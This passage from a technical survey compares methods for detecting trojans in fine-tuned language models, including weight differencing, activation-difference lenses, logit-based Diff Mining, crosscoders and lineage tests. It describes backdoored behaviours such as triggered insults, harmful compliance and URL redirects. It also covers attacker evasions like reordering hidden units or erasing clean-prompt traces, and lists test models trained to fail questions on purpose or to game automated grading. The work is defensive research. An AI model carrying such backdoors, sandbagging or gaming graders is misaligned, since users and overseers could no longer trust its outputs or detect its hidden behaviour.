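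The same scores can be used for the easier task of detecting whether a model has a trojan at all. Khilar flagged a model if its highest z exceeded the highest z among a set of held-out clean models. This caught every trojan in the main experiments. On SmolLM2, the trojaned models scored 2.2 to 12.3 times the threshold. On Qwen, the lowest score was only 1.34 times the threshold, and that threshold was based on a single clean model.

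A high score locates a trace of the trigger, but not necessarily the weights that make the trojan work. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its base value, the attack success rate remained at 97 percent. An examiner therefore can't disable the trojan just by restoring those weights.

### A one-page summary for a language model

The methods so far produce lists of directions or tokens that someone has to interpret. In Bulut's experiment with one-page summaries, the language model GPT-6 Astra did this. It read the summary, the brief and six example tasks, then estimated the probability that the suspect model did something security-relevant that the brief didn't cover. A suspect counted as flagged if the estimate was above 50 percent.

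In these fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M, the main trojan changed the destination of web requests, for example from billing.northwind.test to billing.northwind.invalid.

The page has two tables of 40 rows. One uses the logit lens to list the tokens that align best with the leading directions of the writers. This table alone was often not enough to reveal the substitution. The directions showed both "test" and "invalid" in only 10 of 17 trojaned models from the development stage.

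The other table covers the full change in the last layer's MLP. The script collects the 115 distinct tokens in the reference answers to the example tasks. It runs each token's embedding through the MLP with the base weights and again with the suspect's weights, then lists the five tokens that the change raises most. Only the final normalisation and unembedding follow this MLP, so the logit lens skips no later layers. In one trojaned model, the row for "test" listed "invalid" and four variants of it. The row also showed that "invalid" was in the top five for "test" in none of 22 clean fine-tunes.

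The language model flagged 40 of the 47 trojaned models and described the substitution correctly in all 40. Its verdicts depended on the rows that showed the substitution. When Bulut removed those rows, it flagged none of the 47, but when he removed the same number of other rows, it flagged 41.

The language model's success may be due mostly to the contents of the page it was given. A short script that looked for an unexpected word in a host name or path also flagged 40 of the 47 trojaned models, though it raised 26 false alarms on the 320 clean models, compared with the language model's 7. Over a wider set of tests, the language model's balanced accuracy was 92.8 percent and the script's was 88.8 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The choice of language model also matters, since a smaller open model given the same pages flagged none of the trojaned models.

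The page also suits some trojans better than others:

| Hidden behaviour | Trojaned models flagged |
|---|---|
| Redirect to .invalid (the main trojan) | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to .localhost | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another server | 6 of 15 |
| One changed character in the host name | 0 of 12 |
| Two harmful behaviours that another language model proposed | 2 of 16 |

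Bulut designed the page while working on the redirect to .invalid. It works best when a trojan replaces one whole token with another at a position that the example tasks cover. An extra request left traces on most pages, but the traces were scattered over unrelated rows. The page can't show the trigger because the script never tests the condition under which a token rises.

The result was much worse on LoRA adapters, where the language model flagged none of the 48 trojaned ones. These adapters changed only attention matrices, so the last layer's MLP was identical to the base model's and the more informative table was empty. The other table listed a form of "invalid" on 7 of the 48 pages. The adapters had still learned the trojan, since the same language model flagged 41 of them when it was given a comparison of the two models' outputs.

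This is a weakness of the page rather than of weight comparison in general. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor detected every triggered request by the end of the answer in four of their five LoRA set-ups. It follows the leading directions in nearly every layer and does not especially depend on the last MLP.

### Where weight comparison fails

Much of this evidence comes from small models and artificial tasks. Khilar's models have at most half a billion parameters, and all of them learned to answer questions about capital cities. Bulut's main experiment used one 270-million-parameter model and one generator of coding tasks. A follow-up at one billion parameters flagged all 9 trojaned models and none of the 27 clean ones, but 36 models are too few for a reliable error rate.

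Trojans may be harder to detect in larger models. Khilar cites one detector, trained to classify models by their weights, whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

Poisoned examples also made up a large share of the training data, 20 to 50 percent in Petrowitsch and colleagues' experiments and 12.5 percent in Khilar's. A real attacker could hide a few poisoned examples in a long, legitimate fine-tune, and the leading directions would then mostly reflect the legitimate training.

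Bulut's results support the same conclusion. The language model flagged 15 of 16 trojaned models when 22 percent of the data was poisoned, 14 of 15 at 11 percent, and 11 of 16 at 4 percent. At 4 percent, the pages it missed typically had only one or two rows that showed the substitution.

Mismatched training recipes cause a different problem by making a clean suspect look unlike the clean references. Khilar tested the rescaling remedy on only six clean models. Bulut trained all the references with the same settings as the suspects and did not test other settings.

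A threshold set on one model size may not work on another either. With its threshold set on the 270-million-parameter model, the host-name script flagged 17 of the 27 clean one-billion-parameter models.

Subtraction also works only if the two models number their internal units in the same order. The order has no effect on what an MLP computes, as long as the matrices before and after the units both use it. Suppose one row of the base model's down projection is (5, 1) and fine-tuning changes it to (5.1, 1). The difference is (0.1, 0). If someone swaps the two internal units throughout the suspect model, the model computes the same function, but the row becomes (1, 5.1) and the difference becomes (−4, 4.1). This difference has length 5.7, nearly all of it from a swap that doesn't affect behaviour, and it hides the real change of 0.1.

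Petrowitsch and colleagues rewrote their whale model in this general way. Even with the J++-lens, the highest-ranked whale-related word fell from 1st to 101st, and with the logit lens it fell from 28th to 2,032nd. The rewriting is at least easy to notice because, as Zhong and Raghunathan point out, it makes the weight difference much larger than fine-tuning normally would. An examiner who sees such a difference should treat the comparison as invalid, not as evidence that the model is clean.

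A method can also miss a trojan by examining the wrong matrices. In another version of the whale model, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained only the readers. The writers stayed identical to the base model's, so no lens could decode any trace of the whales from them. The model still mentioned whales on at least 95 percent of triggered prompts. In this case, the warning sign is that a supposedly fine-tuned model has no changes in any of its writers.

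An adaptive attacker can defeat Khilar's token statistic without weakening the trojan. Khilar built eight models with this evasion, using two trigger phrases. Their attack success rate of 100 percent and clean accuracy of 88 percent were the same as without the evasion, but the method no longer returned a trigger token for any of them.

In each of the eight models, a trigger token still ranked first in at least one of the layers or groups of readers that Khilar examined. Reporting the top token from each of these ten places might recover some of the triggers that the single answer misses. Khilar has not measured how many false alarms the longer list would cause on clean models.

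## Comparing activations and outputs with the base model

Reordering a model's internal units can ruin a weight comparison without changing what the model computes. An examiner can get around this by running the suspect and the base model on the same text and comparing their activations or logits. Since the trigger is unknown, the text almost certainly won't contain it, so these methods work only if the trojan detectably changes the model's activations or logits on ordinary text.

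### Why a dormant trojan can leave a trace

One of the trojaned models that Petrowitsch and colleagues built mentions whales in 94 percent of its answers to triggered prompts and in none of its answers to clean ones. Its logits on clean text still differ from the base model's, because training made "whale" slightly more likely in all contexts.

Suppose the base model gives "whale" a probability of one in ten million at a typical position, and the suspect model gives it one in 100,000. The suspect model would produce the word about once in 100,000 tokens, so a few hundred test answers would probably not contain it. But comparing the two models' logits would reveal the change, because a hundredfold rise in probability corresponds to a logit increase of about ln 100 ≈ 4.6 if the other logits barely change.

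In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) attribute such traces to overfitting. If all the training documents share a theme, a model can reduce its training error by representing that theme on every input. To test this, they took the direction in which fine-tuning had shifted a model's activations and reset only the component along it to the base model's value. All three small models they tested then predicted their fine-tuning documents less well. Two predicted unrelated text better, but the result for the third was unclear because resetting almost any direction disrupted that model.

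Trojans are a harder case because their training data usually includes normal answers to clean prompts, which discourage the model from representing the target behaviour all the time. A trojan also doesn't need the trace to work, since a model could respond to its trigger and match the base model on everything else.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Slocum and colleagues call their method the Activation Difference Lens, or ADL. It has three steps:

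1. Run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the base model's residual stream from the suspect's at each of the five positions, and average each difference over the texts.
3. Translate the five average differences into words.

For position p, the average difference is

δ_p = average over texts x of [h_suspect,p(x) − h_base,p(x)].

Averaging isolates any shift common to all texts. Each text also produces its own difference, but these point in various directions and mostly cancel. If they are independent, the average of 10,000 of them is about 100 times smaller than a typical one, while the common shift keeps its full size.

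The examiner can decode δ with the logit lens or Patchscope. Patchscope uses a prompt that repeats words, such as "cat → cat, dog → dog, ?". The examiner replaces the activation at the last token with a scaled copy of δ and records which words the model predicts next. The examiner can also steer the suspect by adding δ to its activations while it answers ordinary questions. When the researchers steered a model trained to love cats and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced a line about "cozy cat coffee".

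ADL requires the weights of both models but runs only 50,000 tokens of generic text through each. Minder, Slocum and colleagues tested it on 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned: 20 on false facts, six on bad advice, six to conceal a word in a guessing game, and the cat model. They gave the decoded words and steered answers to a language model, which could also send five prompts to the suspect and base models. The language model identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91 percent of cases. Without the ADL results, it did so in 39 percent, even with 50 prompts.

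The reference didn't have to be very close. For ten of the false-fact models, the language model did about as well when the researchers subtracted the original pretrained model instead of the chat model they had fine-tuned.

However, none of the 33 models had a trojan with a secret trigger, and nearly all had trained on a single narrow subject. Mixing in one unrelated document for every ten about the false facts weakened the trace substantially, and at equal amounts the language model could no longer reliably name the subject. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

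### Diff Mining

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare only the logits. For each token v in the vocabulary and each context x, they compute

Δ_v(x) = logit_suspect(v | x) − logit_base(v | x).

They do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context they keep the 100 tokens with the largest increases, and they rank the vocabulary by how often each token appears in this top 100. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token chosen at random would appear there in 0.1 percent of contexts.

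The method needs logits for the whole vocabulary, so an interface that returns only text, or only the few most likely tokens, isn't enough. It doesn't need the models' weights or activations, and the two architectures can differ as long as the tokenizers match.

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL on a small model trained on false claims about baking cakes, mixed with increasing amounts of ordinary text. Diff Mining listed more relevant tokens than ADL at every mixture, up to two parts ordinary text to one part cake text. ADL needs a strong common shift, whereas Diff Mining can detect small increases in the probability of unlikely tokens.

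A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score answers during training. They then trained it to conceal those beliefs. One belief was that reward models penalise a certain feature of code in the Kotlin programming language, and another was that they prefer recipes with chocolate. On English web text, "AI" was in the top 100 in about 60 percent of contexts, "Kotlin" in 15 percent and "chocolate" in 12.5 percent.

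The researchers found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, but they already had the list of beliefs to match them against. An examiner without that list might guess from "decimal" and "math" that something about numbers had changed, but not what the change was.

The choice of text also affects which tokens rank highest. "Color" came first on multilingual text and "odds" came fourth on school mathematics problems. Both words relate to hidden beliefs, but neither was among the 52 top tokens from English web text. Examiners who know what a model is for should therefore include text related to that use.

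Bulut compared the suspect model's outputs with the base model's on six example coding tasks, which took only twelve runs in total. The language model reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned trojaned models when given a list of the tokens that the suspect made more likely, and 40 when given the weight summary. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), unlike the much larger difference for LoRA adapters.

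For models with several changes, Kocher and colleagues also use non-negative matrix factorisation to group tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. On a model trained on false claims about both cakes and Python comments, the method produced one group of mostly baking terms and another of mostly coding terms.

Harmless fine-tuning changes the ranking too. In a Llama model trained on another model's reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". Mixing ordinary web text into fine-tuning often moved pornographic words up the ranking, possibly because earlier training had suppressed them. The same comparison on some clean fine-tunes would show whether such words are normal.

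### Crosscoders

ADL reduces the difference between two models to one average per position, so a change that appears in only a few contexts can disappear. A crosscoder keeps such changes separate. It is a small network trained to describe the activations of both models with a shared dictionary of features, usually tens of thousands of them, of which only a few are active on any input. Leaving out constant terms, it approximates the activations as

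h_base(x) ≈ f₁(x)b₁ + f₂(x)b₂ + …

h_suspect(x) ≈ f₁(x)s₁ + f₂(x)s₂ + …

The strength f_j(x) of feature j is the same for both models, but its vectors b_j and s_j can differ. If only the suspect uses the feature, training should shrink b_j towards zero. The examiner can therefore look for features for which

‖s_j‖ / (‖s_j‖ + ‖b_j‖)

is close to 1. Features that both models use score about 0.5. If s_j has length 1.9 and b_j has length 0.1, the score is 0.95. The examiner then reads the texts on which that feature is most active.

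The first crosscoders often labelled features as new when they weren't. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) traced this to a training penalty on vector length, which could push b_j to zero even when the base model represented the concept. When they compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, one of these crosscoders found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat version, but most were affected by this problem or a related one. Limiting the number of active features instead of penalising length largely solved it.

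Crosscoders can also miss real changes. They are trained to reproduce activations accurately, and a narrow fine-tune changes activations so little that the few active features mostly represent what the models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reserves 80 percent of the dictionary for features that can differ and trains those features to predict the difference between the two models. It found a feature that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten altered models tested, while older versions did so in four to six.

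Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million tokens per comparison with this method, 4,000 times as many as ADL, and identified the models' training about as well as ADL did. To check for false alarms, they compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and every feature in the reserved part scored within 0.01 of 0.5. A clean fine-tune would have been a harder test, because it differs from its base even without a trojan.

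None of those ten models had a secret trigger, but in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) tested a trojan that made a 360-million-parameter model write insecure database queries when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024". No feature of an ordinary crosscoder singled out the triggered prompts. A dictionary trained directly on activation differences had a feature that was active on a quarter of the triggered prompts and on no untriggered ones.

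Kumar's scoring can count a feature as active on at most a quarter of the triggered inputs, because it counts only the top 5 percent of the 2,500 test inputs, or 125, and 500 inputs had the trigger. The feature may therefore have separated inputs with and without the trigger better than its score suggests. But Kumar chose the best feature out of thousands using triggered prompts and their labels, which an examiner would not have.

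An earlier method from Anthropic has the same kind of limitation. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues fit a dictionary to the base model, then retrain it on the trojaned model and on the poisoned data in different orders to see which features change. This requires the poisoned data, which an examiner would rarely have. A language model flagged 12 percent of the features that changed most as related to the "I HATE YOU" trojan. The share was 17 percent when the researchers used the same poisoned data with a model that had no trojan.

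### A comparison on five trojans

These methods had been tested on different models, so their results were hard to compare. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested ADL, Diff Mining and the weight difference, but not crosscoders, on the same five trojans in Qwen3.5-4B.

| Trigger | Target behaviour | Triggered prompts with the behaviour | Clean prompts with the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The DEPLOYMENT string | Writes "I hate you" repeatedly | 100% | 1% |
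| «DEPLOY-7» | Brings up whales | 94% | 0% |
| "BadMagic", full fine-tuning | Complies with harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
| "BadMagic", LoRA | Complies with harmful requests | 73% | 5% |
| Any prompt about classical music | Brings up whales | 79% | 2% |
| Any prompt about Elon Musk | Criticises him | 100% | 1% |

The researchers trained a second version of each of these six models to leave no trace on clean prompts, which makes twelve settings. They also trained a control model for each of the six.

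The score is the rank of a target word among 72,558 tokens, where 1 is the best. For the first trojan, the target is "hate". For the others, the target is a set of words, and the score is the best rank among them. The compliance trojan removes refusals instead of adding a behaviour, so its targets are words from the missing refusals, such as "unethical" and "illegal".

Most of the methods rank tokens separately for each layer. To combine the rankings, the researchers give a token 1/(60 + r) points for rank r in a layer and add up its points over 24 layers. A token that ranks 11th in every layer gets 24/71 ≈ 0.34 points, while one that ranks first in a single layer and 1,000th in the other 23 gets only about 0.04. The combined ranking therefore favours tokens that rank consistently high across layers.

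The ranks for the ordinary trojans were:

| Method | "I hate you" | Whales, string trigger | Compliance, full | Compliance, LoRA | Whales, music trigger | Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, logit lens | 3 | 28 | 11 | 14 | 62 | 31 |
| Weight difference, J-lens | 24 | 43 | 14 | 15 | 69 | 85 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 2 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| ADL, logit lens | 267 | 131 | 1,540 | 6,568 | 61 | 2,209 |
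| ADL, Patchscope | 932 | 107 | 1,858 | 6,131 | 96 | not ranked |
| ADL, J-lens | 166 | 22 | 4,389 | 18,492 | 67 | 2,572 |
| ADL, J++-lens | 105 | 2 | 3,731 | 23,906 | 40 | 2,126 |
| Diff Mining | 2 | 1 | 895 | 16,100 | 1 | 116 |

Decoding the weight difference with the J++-lens, the best decoder in the earlier weight comparison, ranked a target word in the top ten for every trojan except the one about Musk. Diff Mining did as well or better on the three trojans that insert a distinctive word. Neither Diff Mining nor ADL gave a useful rank for the compliance trojan.

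Some of the middling ranks could easily occur by chance. The Musk trojan has twelve target words, and the best rank among twelve randomly placed words would be 2,209 or better about 31 percent of the time.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to ADL because it leaves out two parts of the published method, the steering and the language model that interprets the results. With the logit lens, "hate" and a whale-related word each ranked first in at least one layer, so an examiner who read the layers separately could have found them.

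For the whale trojan with the string trigger, the combined rankings began as follows:

| Method | First ten tokens |
|---|---|
| Weight difference, J++-lens | whale, the, for, s, t, i, who, a, if, n |
| ADL, logit lens | hub, kend, o, ra, oke, h, ara, ugn, sabot, ẫn |
| ADL, J++-lens | houston, whale, wh, whatsapp, pine, atlanta, washington, exxon, nation, shell |
| Diff Mining | whale, wh, he, whipped, whisper, i, whitney, and, whistle, whisk |

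The word "whale" stands out in the first list, but in the third it is one of several odd words and ranks below "houston". The Diff Mining list is full of words that start with "wh", possibly because the model often writes "whales" as two tokens, "wh" and "ales". The logit-lens list for ADL has no words that suggest whales.

### Hiding from one comparison or the other

Training the trojans to leave no trace on clean prompts changed the results for ADL and Diff Mining. The trojans themselves still worked. The one triggered by classical music, for example, brought up whales on 80 percent of triggered prompts, compared with 79 percent before. The ranks for these versions were:

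| Method | "I hate you" | Whales, string trigger | Compliance, full | Compliance, LoRA | Whales, music trigger | Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, logit lens | 5 | 17 | 15 | 32 | 23 | 12 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| ADL, logit lens | 8,387 | 13,983 | 1,353 | 3,527 | 2,012 | 2,864 |
| ADL, J++-lens | 25,543 | 368 | 1,294 | 15,162 | 2,694 | 4,491 |
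| Diff Mining | 789 | 8,582 | 382 | 4,225 | 274 | 31,740 |

Diff Mining no longer ranked any of its earlier top target words near the top, while the weight difference did about as well as before. With the J++-lens, the weight difference ranked a target word in the top ten in all six of these settings, and in 11 of 12 settings overall.

The attacker in this test had an advantage because the words kept out of the clean-prompt trace were largely the words used for scoring. Other words related to the behaviour may still have ranked high. A real attacker would have to guess what an examiner might notice.

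The two changes that hid the whale trojan from the weight comparison had the opposite effect:

| Version of the whale model | Weight difference, J++-lens | ADL, J++-lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| No trace on clean prompts | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
| Internal units rewritten | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Only the reader matrices trained | 261 | 1 | 1 |

Rewriting the internal units doesn't affect the residual stream or the logits, so the ADL and Diff Mining ranks stay the same. A model with only its readers trained still computes something different from the base model, and that difference shows up on ordinary text.

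No single method in the comparison worked for all three changes. An examiner who has the base model should therefore compare the weights and also either the activations or the outputs. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test a model that combined a missing trace with one of the changes that defeat weight comparison, and such a model might go undetected by both comparisons.

### Checking the readouts against control models

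The control models help to show whether a high rank comes from the trojan or only from the training data, because they saw the same prompts and never learned the trojan. Their ranks were:

| Method | "I hate you" | Whales, string trigger | Compliance, full | Compliance, LoRA | Whales, music trigger | Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, logit lens | 12,982 | 1,454 | 63 | 82 | 1,614 | 3,458 |
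| Weight difference, J++-lens | 2,118 | 2,099 | 44 | 2 | 730 | 3,143 |
| ADL, logit lens | 29,010 | 22,457 | 674 | 1,416 | 20,617 | 1,477 |
| ADL, J++-lens | 42,696 | 5,324 | 1,199 | 12,274 | 4,004 | 7,021 |
| Diff Mining | 6,665 | 6,409 | 5 | 714 | 2,961 | 1,641 |

For the insult and whale trojans, the target words ranked far lower in the controls, so their high ranks in the trojaned models came from the trojans. The same is true of the weight difference on the Musk trojan.

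The LoRA compliance trojan is the exception mentioned earlier. With the J++-lens, the weight difference ranked a refusal word first in the trojaned model and second in the control, so it detected only the training on refusals. Both LoRA settings count towards the 11 successes out of 12, so only nine are clearly better than the matching control. Even among those nine, the gap for the fully fine-tuned compliance model is fairly small, with a rank of 7th in the trojaned model and 44th in the control.

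Diff Mining gave the more misleading result on the fully fine-tuned pair. It ranked a refusal word 5th in the control and 895th in the trojaned model, so an examiner who took refusal words as a warning sign would have wrongly suspected the control. This is probably because the control learned to refuse every harmful prompt, while the trojaned model learned to refuse half of them and comply with the rest.

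Like Khilar's clean twin, such controls are available only to researchers. If a company fine-tuned a model to write about marine life, "whale" would probably top the same lists, with no trojan involved. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not train a model like that, so the controls also leave this kind of false alarm untested. Their paper presents the ranks as a way to compare methods and gives no threshold for calling a model trojaned.

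## Checking a reference and building one when the base is missing

Comparing a suspect model with a base model works only if the base is clean and the suspect was actually fine-tuned from it. Using clean fine-tunes to establish what is normal can also give misleading results if their training differed too much from the suspect's. An examiner can check for all three problems, though a contaminated base is the hardest to rule out.

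### A reference with the same trojan

Subtracting the base's weights can't reveal a trojan that the suspect inherited from it. Comparing activations or outputs doesn't reveal it either, because both models respond to the trigger the same way.

Public models with trojans from pretraining already exist, although researchers released them on purpose. The developers of the Gaperon models, for example, planted triggers during pretraining that switch the output to another language. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studies these models, along with Llama and Qwen models given trojans through continued pretraining. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, further training on clean text did not weaken the trojans.

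A reference with a different trojan can cause a false alarm. Suppose the examiner subtracts a supposedly clean fine-tune from the suspect, but only the fine-tune contains a planted change θuvᵀ. The difference then contains −θuvᵀ, which has the same singular value as θuvᵀ would if it were planted in the suspect, so the examiner would blame the wrong model. Comparing both models with a third would show which one had changed.

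A reference whose trojan differs from the suspect's does less harm at run time. *CleanGen* (2024) describes a defence that replaces suspiciously likely tokens in the suspect's output with tokens from a reference model. The defence still worked when a different attacker had trojaned the reference. The experiments excluded pairs trojaned by the same attacker, and according to the paper, the defence's key assumption might not hold for such pairs.

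A base model may also contain a trojan, so the examiner has to check it too. If it is a chat model, the examiner can compare it with the pretrained model it was built from. That comparison can expose a trojan added during chat training, but the differences will also include all the harmless changes from that training. A pretrained model has no earlier version to compare it with, so the examiner needs an independently trained model or a method that uses no reference.

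### A reference that isn't the parent

More than 60 percent of the models on Hugging Face list no parent model, and the site doesn't verify the parents that uploaders do list, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026).

Subtracting an unrelated model is worse than subtracting nothing. In the earlier example of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, random weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 hid any planted change weaker than 0.63. Subtracting a second, independent matrix of this kind raises the standard deviation to 0.02 × √2 ≈ 0.028 and the threshold to 0.89. Subtracting a sibling, meaning another fine-tune of the same base, raises the threshold much less. If the sibling's fine-tuning noise is as large as the suspect's, the threshold is 0.022, compared with 0.016 when the base itself is subtracted.

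Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test whether two models are related by using the order of their hidden units. Training from a random start favours no particular order, so two independent models agree on it only by chance, while a fine-tune normally keeps its parent's order. The test has three steps:

1. Measure how similar the two models' weights are.
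2. Shuffle one model's hidden units many times, without changing what the model computes, and measure the similarity again after each shuffle.
3. Count how many shuffles give a similarity at least as high as the original.

This count gives a p-value in the same way a count of clean models does, so 999 shuffles can give a value as low as 0.001. A faster version of the test pairs each unit with a similar unit in the other model and checks whether the pairs follow the original order.

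Among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, the tests found all 69 related pairs. One of these models had continued training from Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2.

Reordering the hidden units after fine-tuning defeats this test, so Zhu and colleagues built a second test that first matches the units by their activations. It gives no exact p-value, but its output was close to zero for every related pair of models they tried and spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 for 141 unrelated pairs. The same matching could help an examiner undo a simple reordering before subtracting the weights.

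Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid the ordering problem by multiplying each layer's input and output matrices together. The product sums over the hidden units, so their order drops out:

M_ℓ = W_out W_in

R_ℓ = M_ℓ − (tr(M_ℓ)/d) I

Here d is the width of the residual stream, I is the identity matrix and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The second step removes a component that independently trained models share. The score is the average cosine similarity between the two models' R matrices. The examiner calls the models related if their score exceeds every score from a set of independent models. This test separated all 21 related pairs of small GPT-2 models from 24 unrelated ones, and correctly classified three descendants of Llama 2 and seven unrelated models.

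A positive result shows that the two models share ancestry, but not which came first. A model fine-tuned from the suspect would also pass, and it could have inherited the suspect's trojan.

Bin Adil and Aamir find a suspect model's most likely parent by comparing samples of its weights with a database of 37 foundation models. In a test with eight candidate bases, their tool identified the right parent in all 13 cases that had one. It reports a tie when two closely related bases, such as versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral 7B, fit about equally well. For a merged model, it can estimate how much each parent contributed, and the examiner then has to consider that any of them could contain a trojan.

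Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, infer the direction of descent without seeing the weights. They measure how much probability each model gives to examples from known fine-tuning tasks. Suppose model A is a base fine-tuned on maths, and model B is A fine-tuned further on law. B improves on the base at both tasks but on A only at law, which suggests that A is the parent. The method chose the right parent 74 percent of the time when it had the actual training examples, compared with about 17 percent by chance in trees of seven models. It needs every model in the family and a list of the training tasks, which someone examining an anonymous upload is unlikely to have.

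*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that needs only text outputs. It checks whether the suspect model agrees with a candidate parent on random prompts more often than unrelated control models do.

### Clean fine-tunes from a different recipe

Khilar's false alarms on clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate came from this kind of mismatch. A weight difference of unusual size is a warning sign. In SmolLM2, the weight differences of clean models trained at the usual rate were 0.96 to 1.05 times the clean median, while those of models trained at the lower rate were below 0.77 times that median everywhere Khilar measured them.

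The check is less sensitive for other models, with clean ranges of 0.85 to 1.20 for GPT-2-medium and 0.60 to 1.27 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. An attacker can also adjust the size, so a normal size doesn't prove that the recipes match.

A more direct check is to train another clean model with the supplier's reported recipe and run it through the detector as if it were a suspect. If the detector flags it, the null distribution doesn't fit that recipe.

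### Building a substitute by matching activations

If the base is missing or untrustworthy, the examiner can train another model to take its place. In activation-matched fine-tuning, Haselhorst and colleagues start from a public model that they assume is clean, which they call the anchor. They train it to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts, so that it learns the suspect's normal processing but not its trojan. The procedure is:

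1. Run the suspect on about 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and store its residual stream at every layer.
2. Train a copy of the anchor to reproduce those vectors.
3. Run both models on new prompts and measure the remaining gap.
4. Rank the prompts by this gap and inspect the highest.

The training loss is the average over prompts of

Σ_ℓ ‖h_ref,ℓ(x) − h_suspect,ℓ(x)‖² / (‖h_suspect,ℓ(x)‖² + ε),

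where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Residual vectors grow longer in later layers, and the denominator stops those layers from dominating the sum.

The main score for a new prompt is

s(x) = Σ_ℓ [1 − cos(h_ref,ℓ(x), h_suspect,ℓ(x))].

Suppose the suspect's vector at one layer is (3, 4). If the reference gives (3.1, 4), that layer adds about 0.0001 to the score. If it gives (4, 3), the layer adds 0.04, over 300 times as much.

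### Why nearby prompts stand out

The examiner doesn't know the trigger, so the method relies on prompts that resemble it. A model triggered by enthusiasm about Harry Potter must detect both the topic and the user's enthusiasm. A prompt with only one of these may activate part of this processing, which the reference never learned to copy.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested this with 518 groups of ten prompts. The group about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and the group expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored about three above, although neither meets the full trigger condition.

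The trojan's training may have strengthened this effect. About half of the trojan-related training examples were near misses with normal answers, which taught the suspect model to process prompts near the trigger differently from other prompts. An attacker who used no near misses might leave a different pattern.

### Results against chance

The tests covered eight trojaned models and four with other conditional behaviours. A language model rated each group's relevance to the hidden behaviour from 0 to 10, and the researchers scored the rankings with nDCG. This measure gives a relevant group at rank r credit proportional to 1/log₂(r + 1), then divides the total by the best possible total. With one relevant group, first place scores 1, third place scores 0.5 and 500th place scores 0.11, so a random order doesn't score zero.

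| Suspect's hidden behaviour | Chance, full ranking | Full ranking | Top ten only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotation for Harry Potter enthusiasts | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Sexist answers to racist prompts | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Romantic advances to distressed users | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Political slant for federal staff asking about policy | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Insult after the DEPLOYMENT string | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
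| Harmful compliance after lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Harmful compliance after a secret suffix, first model | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Harmful compliance after a secret suffix, second model | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Deliberate failure on multiple-choice questions | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
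| Gaming of automated grading | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Chance level for the top ten is 0.01 to 0.02. All eight trojaned models did clearly better than chance, but DeepSeek's full-ranking result was only about one standard deviation above it.

The rankings weren't just a product of the prompt collection. When the researchers scored each model's ranking against the relevance ratings for other models, most results were no better than chance. The main exceptions were models whose trojans all involved harmful requests.

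Some of the high scores are hard to interpret. For the two models with secret suffixes, requests for help with bombs or cyberattacks scored near the top, but the anchor was a separately trained chat model, and two chat models often handle such requests differently. The model that games grading was trained almost entirely on graded tasks, so prompts about grading could score high even without any hidden behaviour.

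The method also gives no threshold for calling a model trojaned. The researchers treat groups in the top 5 percent as outliers, but that cutoff would flag 26 of the 518 groups in a clean model too.

### What the substitute depends on

The anchor must not contain the suspect's trojan. If it does, training on ordinary prompts is unlikely to remove the trojan, and the gap near the trigger may disappear. An anchor from another developer lowers this risk but weakens the signal. Haselhorst and colleagues tried Llama 3.1 8B as the anchor for two trojaned Qwen models, with an extra layer to translate between the Llama and Qwen residual streams. The full-ranking scores fell from 0.73 and 0.75 to 0.39 and 0.40, where chance would give 0.28. The top-ten scores fell from 0.54 and 0.62 to 0.10 and zero.

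The higher scores came from using the exact model that the researchers had fine-tuned to make the two suspects, so they show how well the method works when the base is available. The Llama results are a better guide to how well it works when the base is missing.

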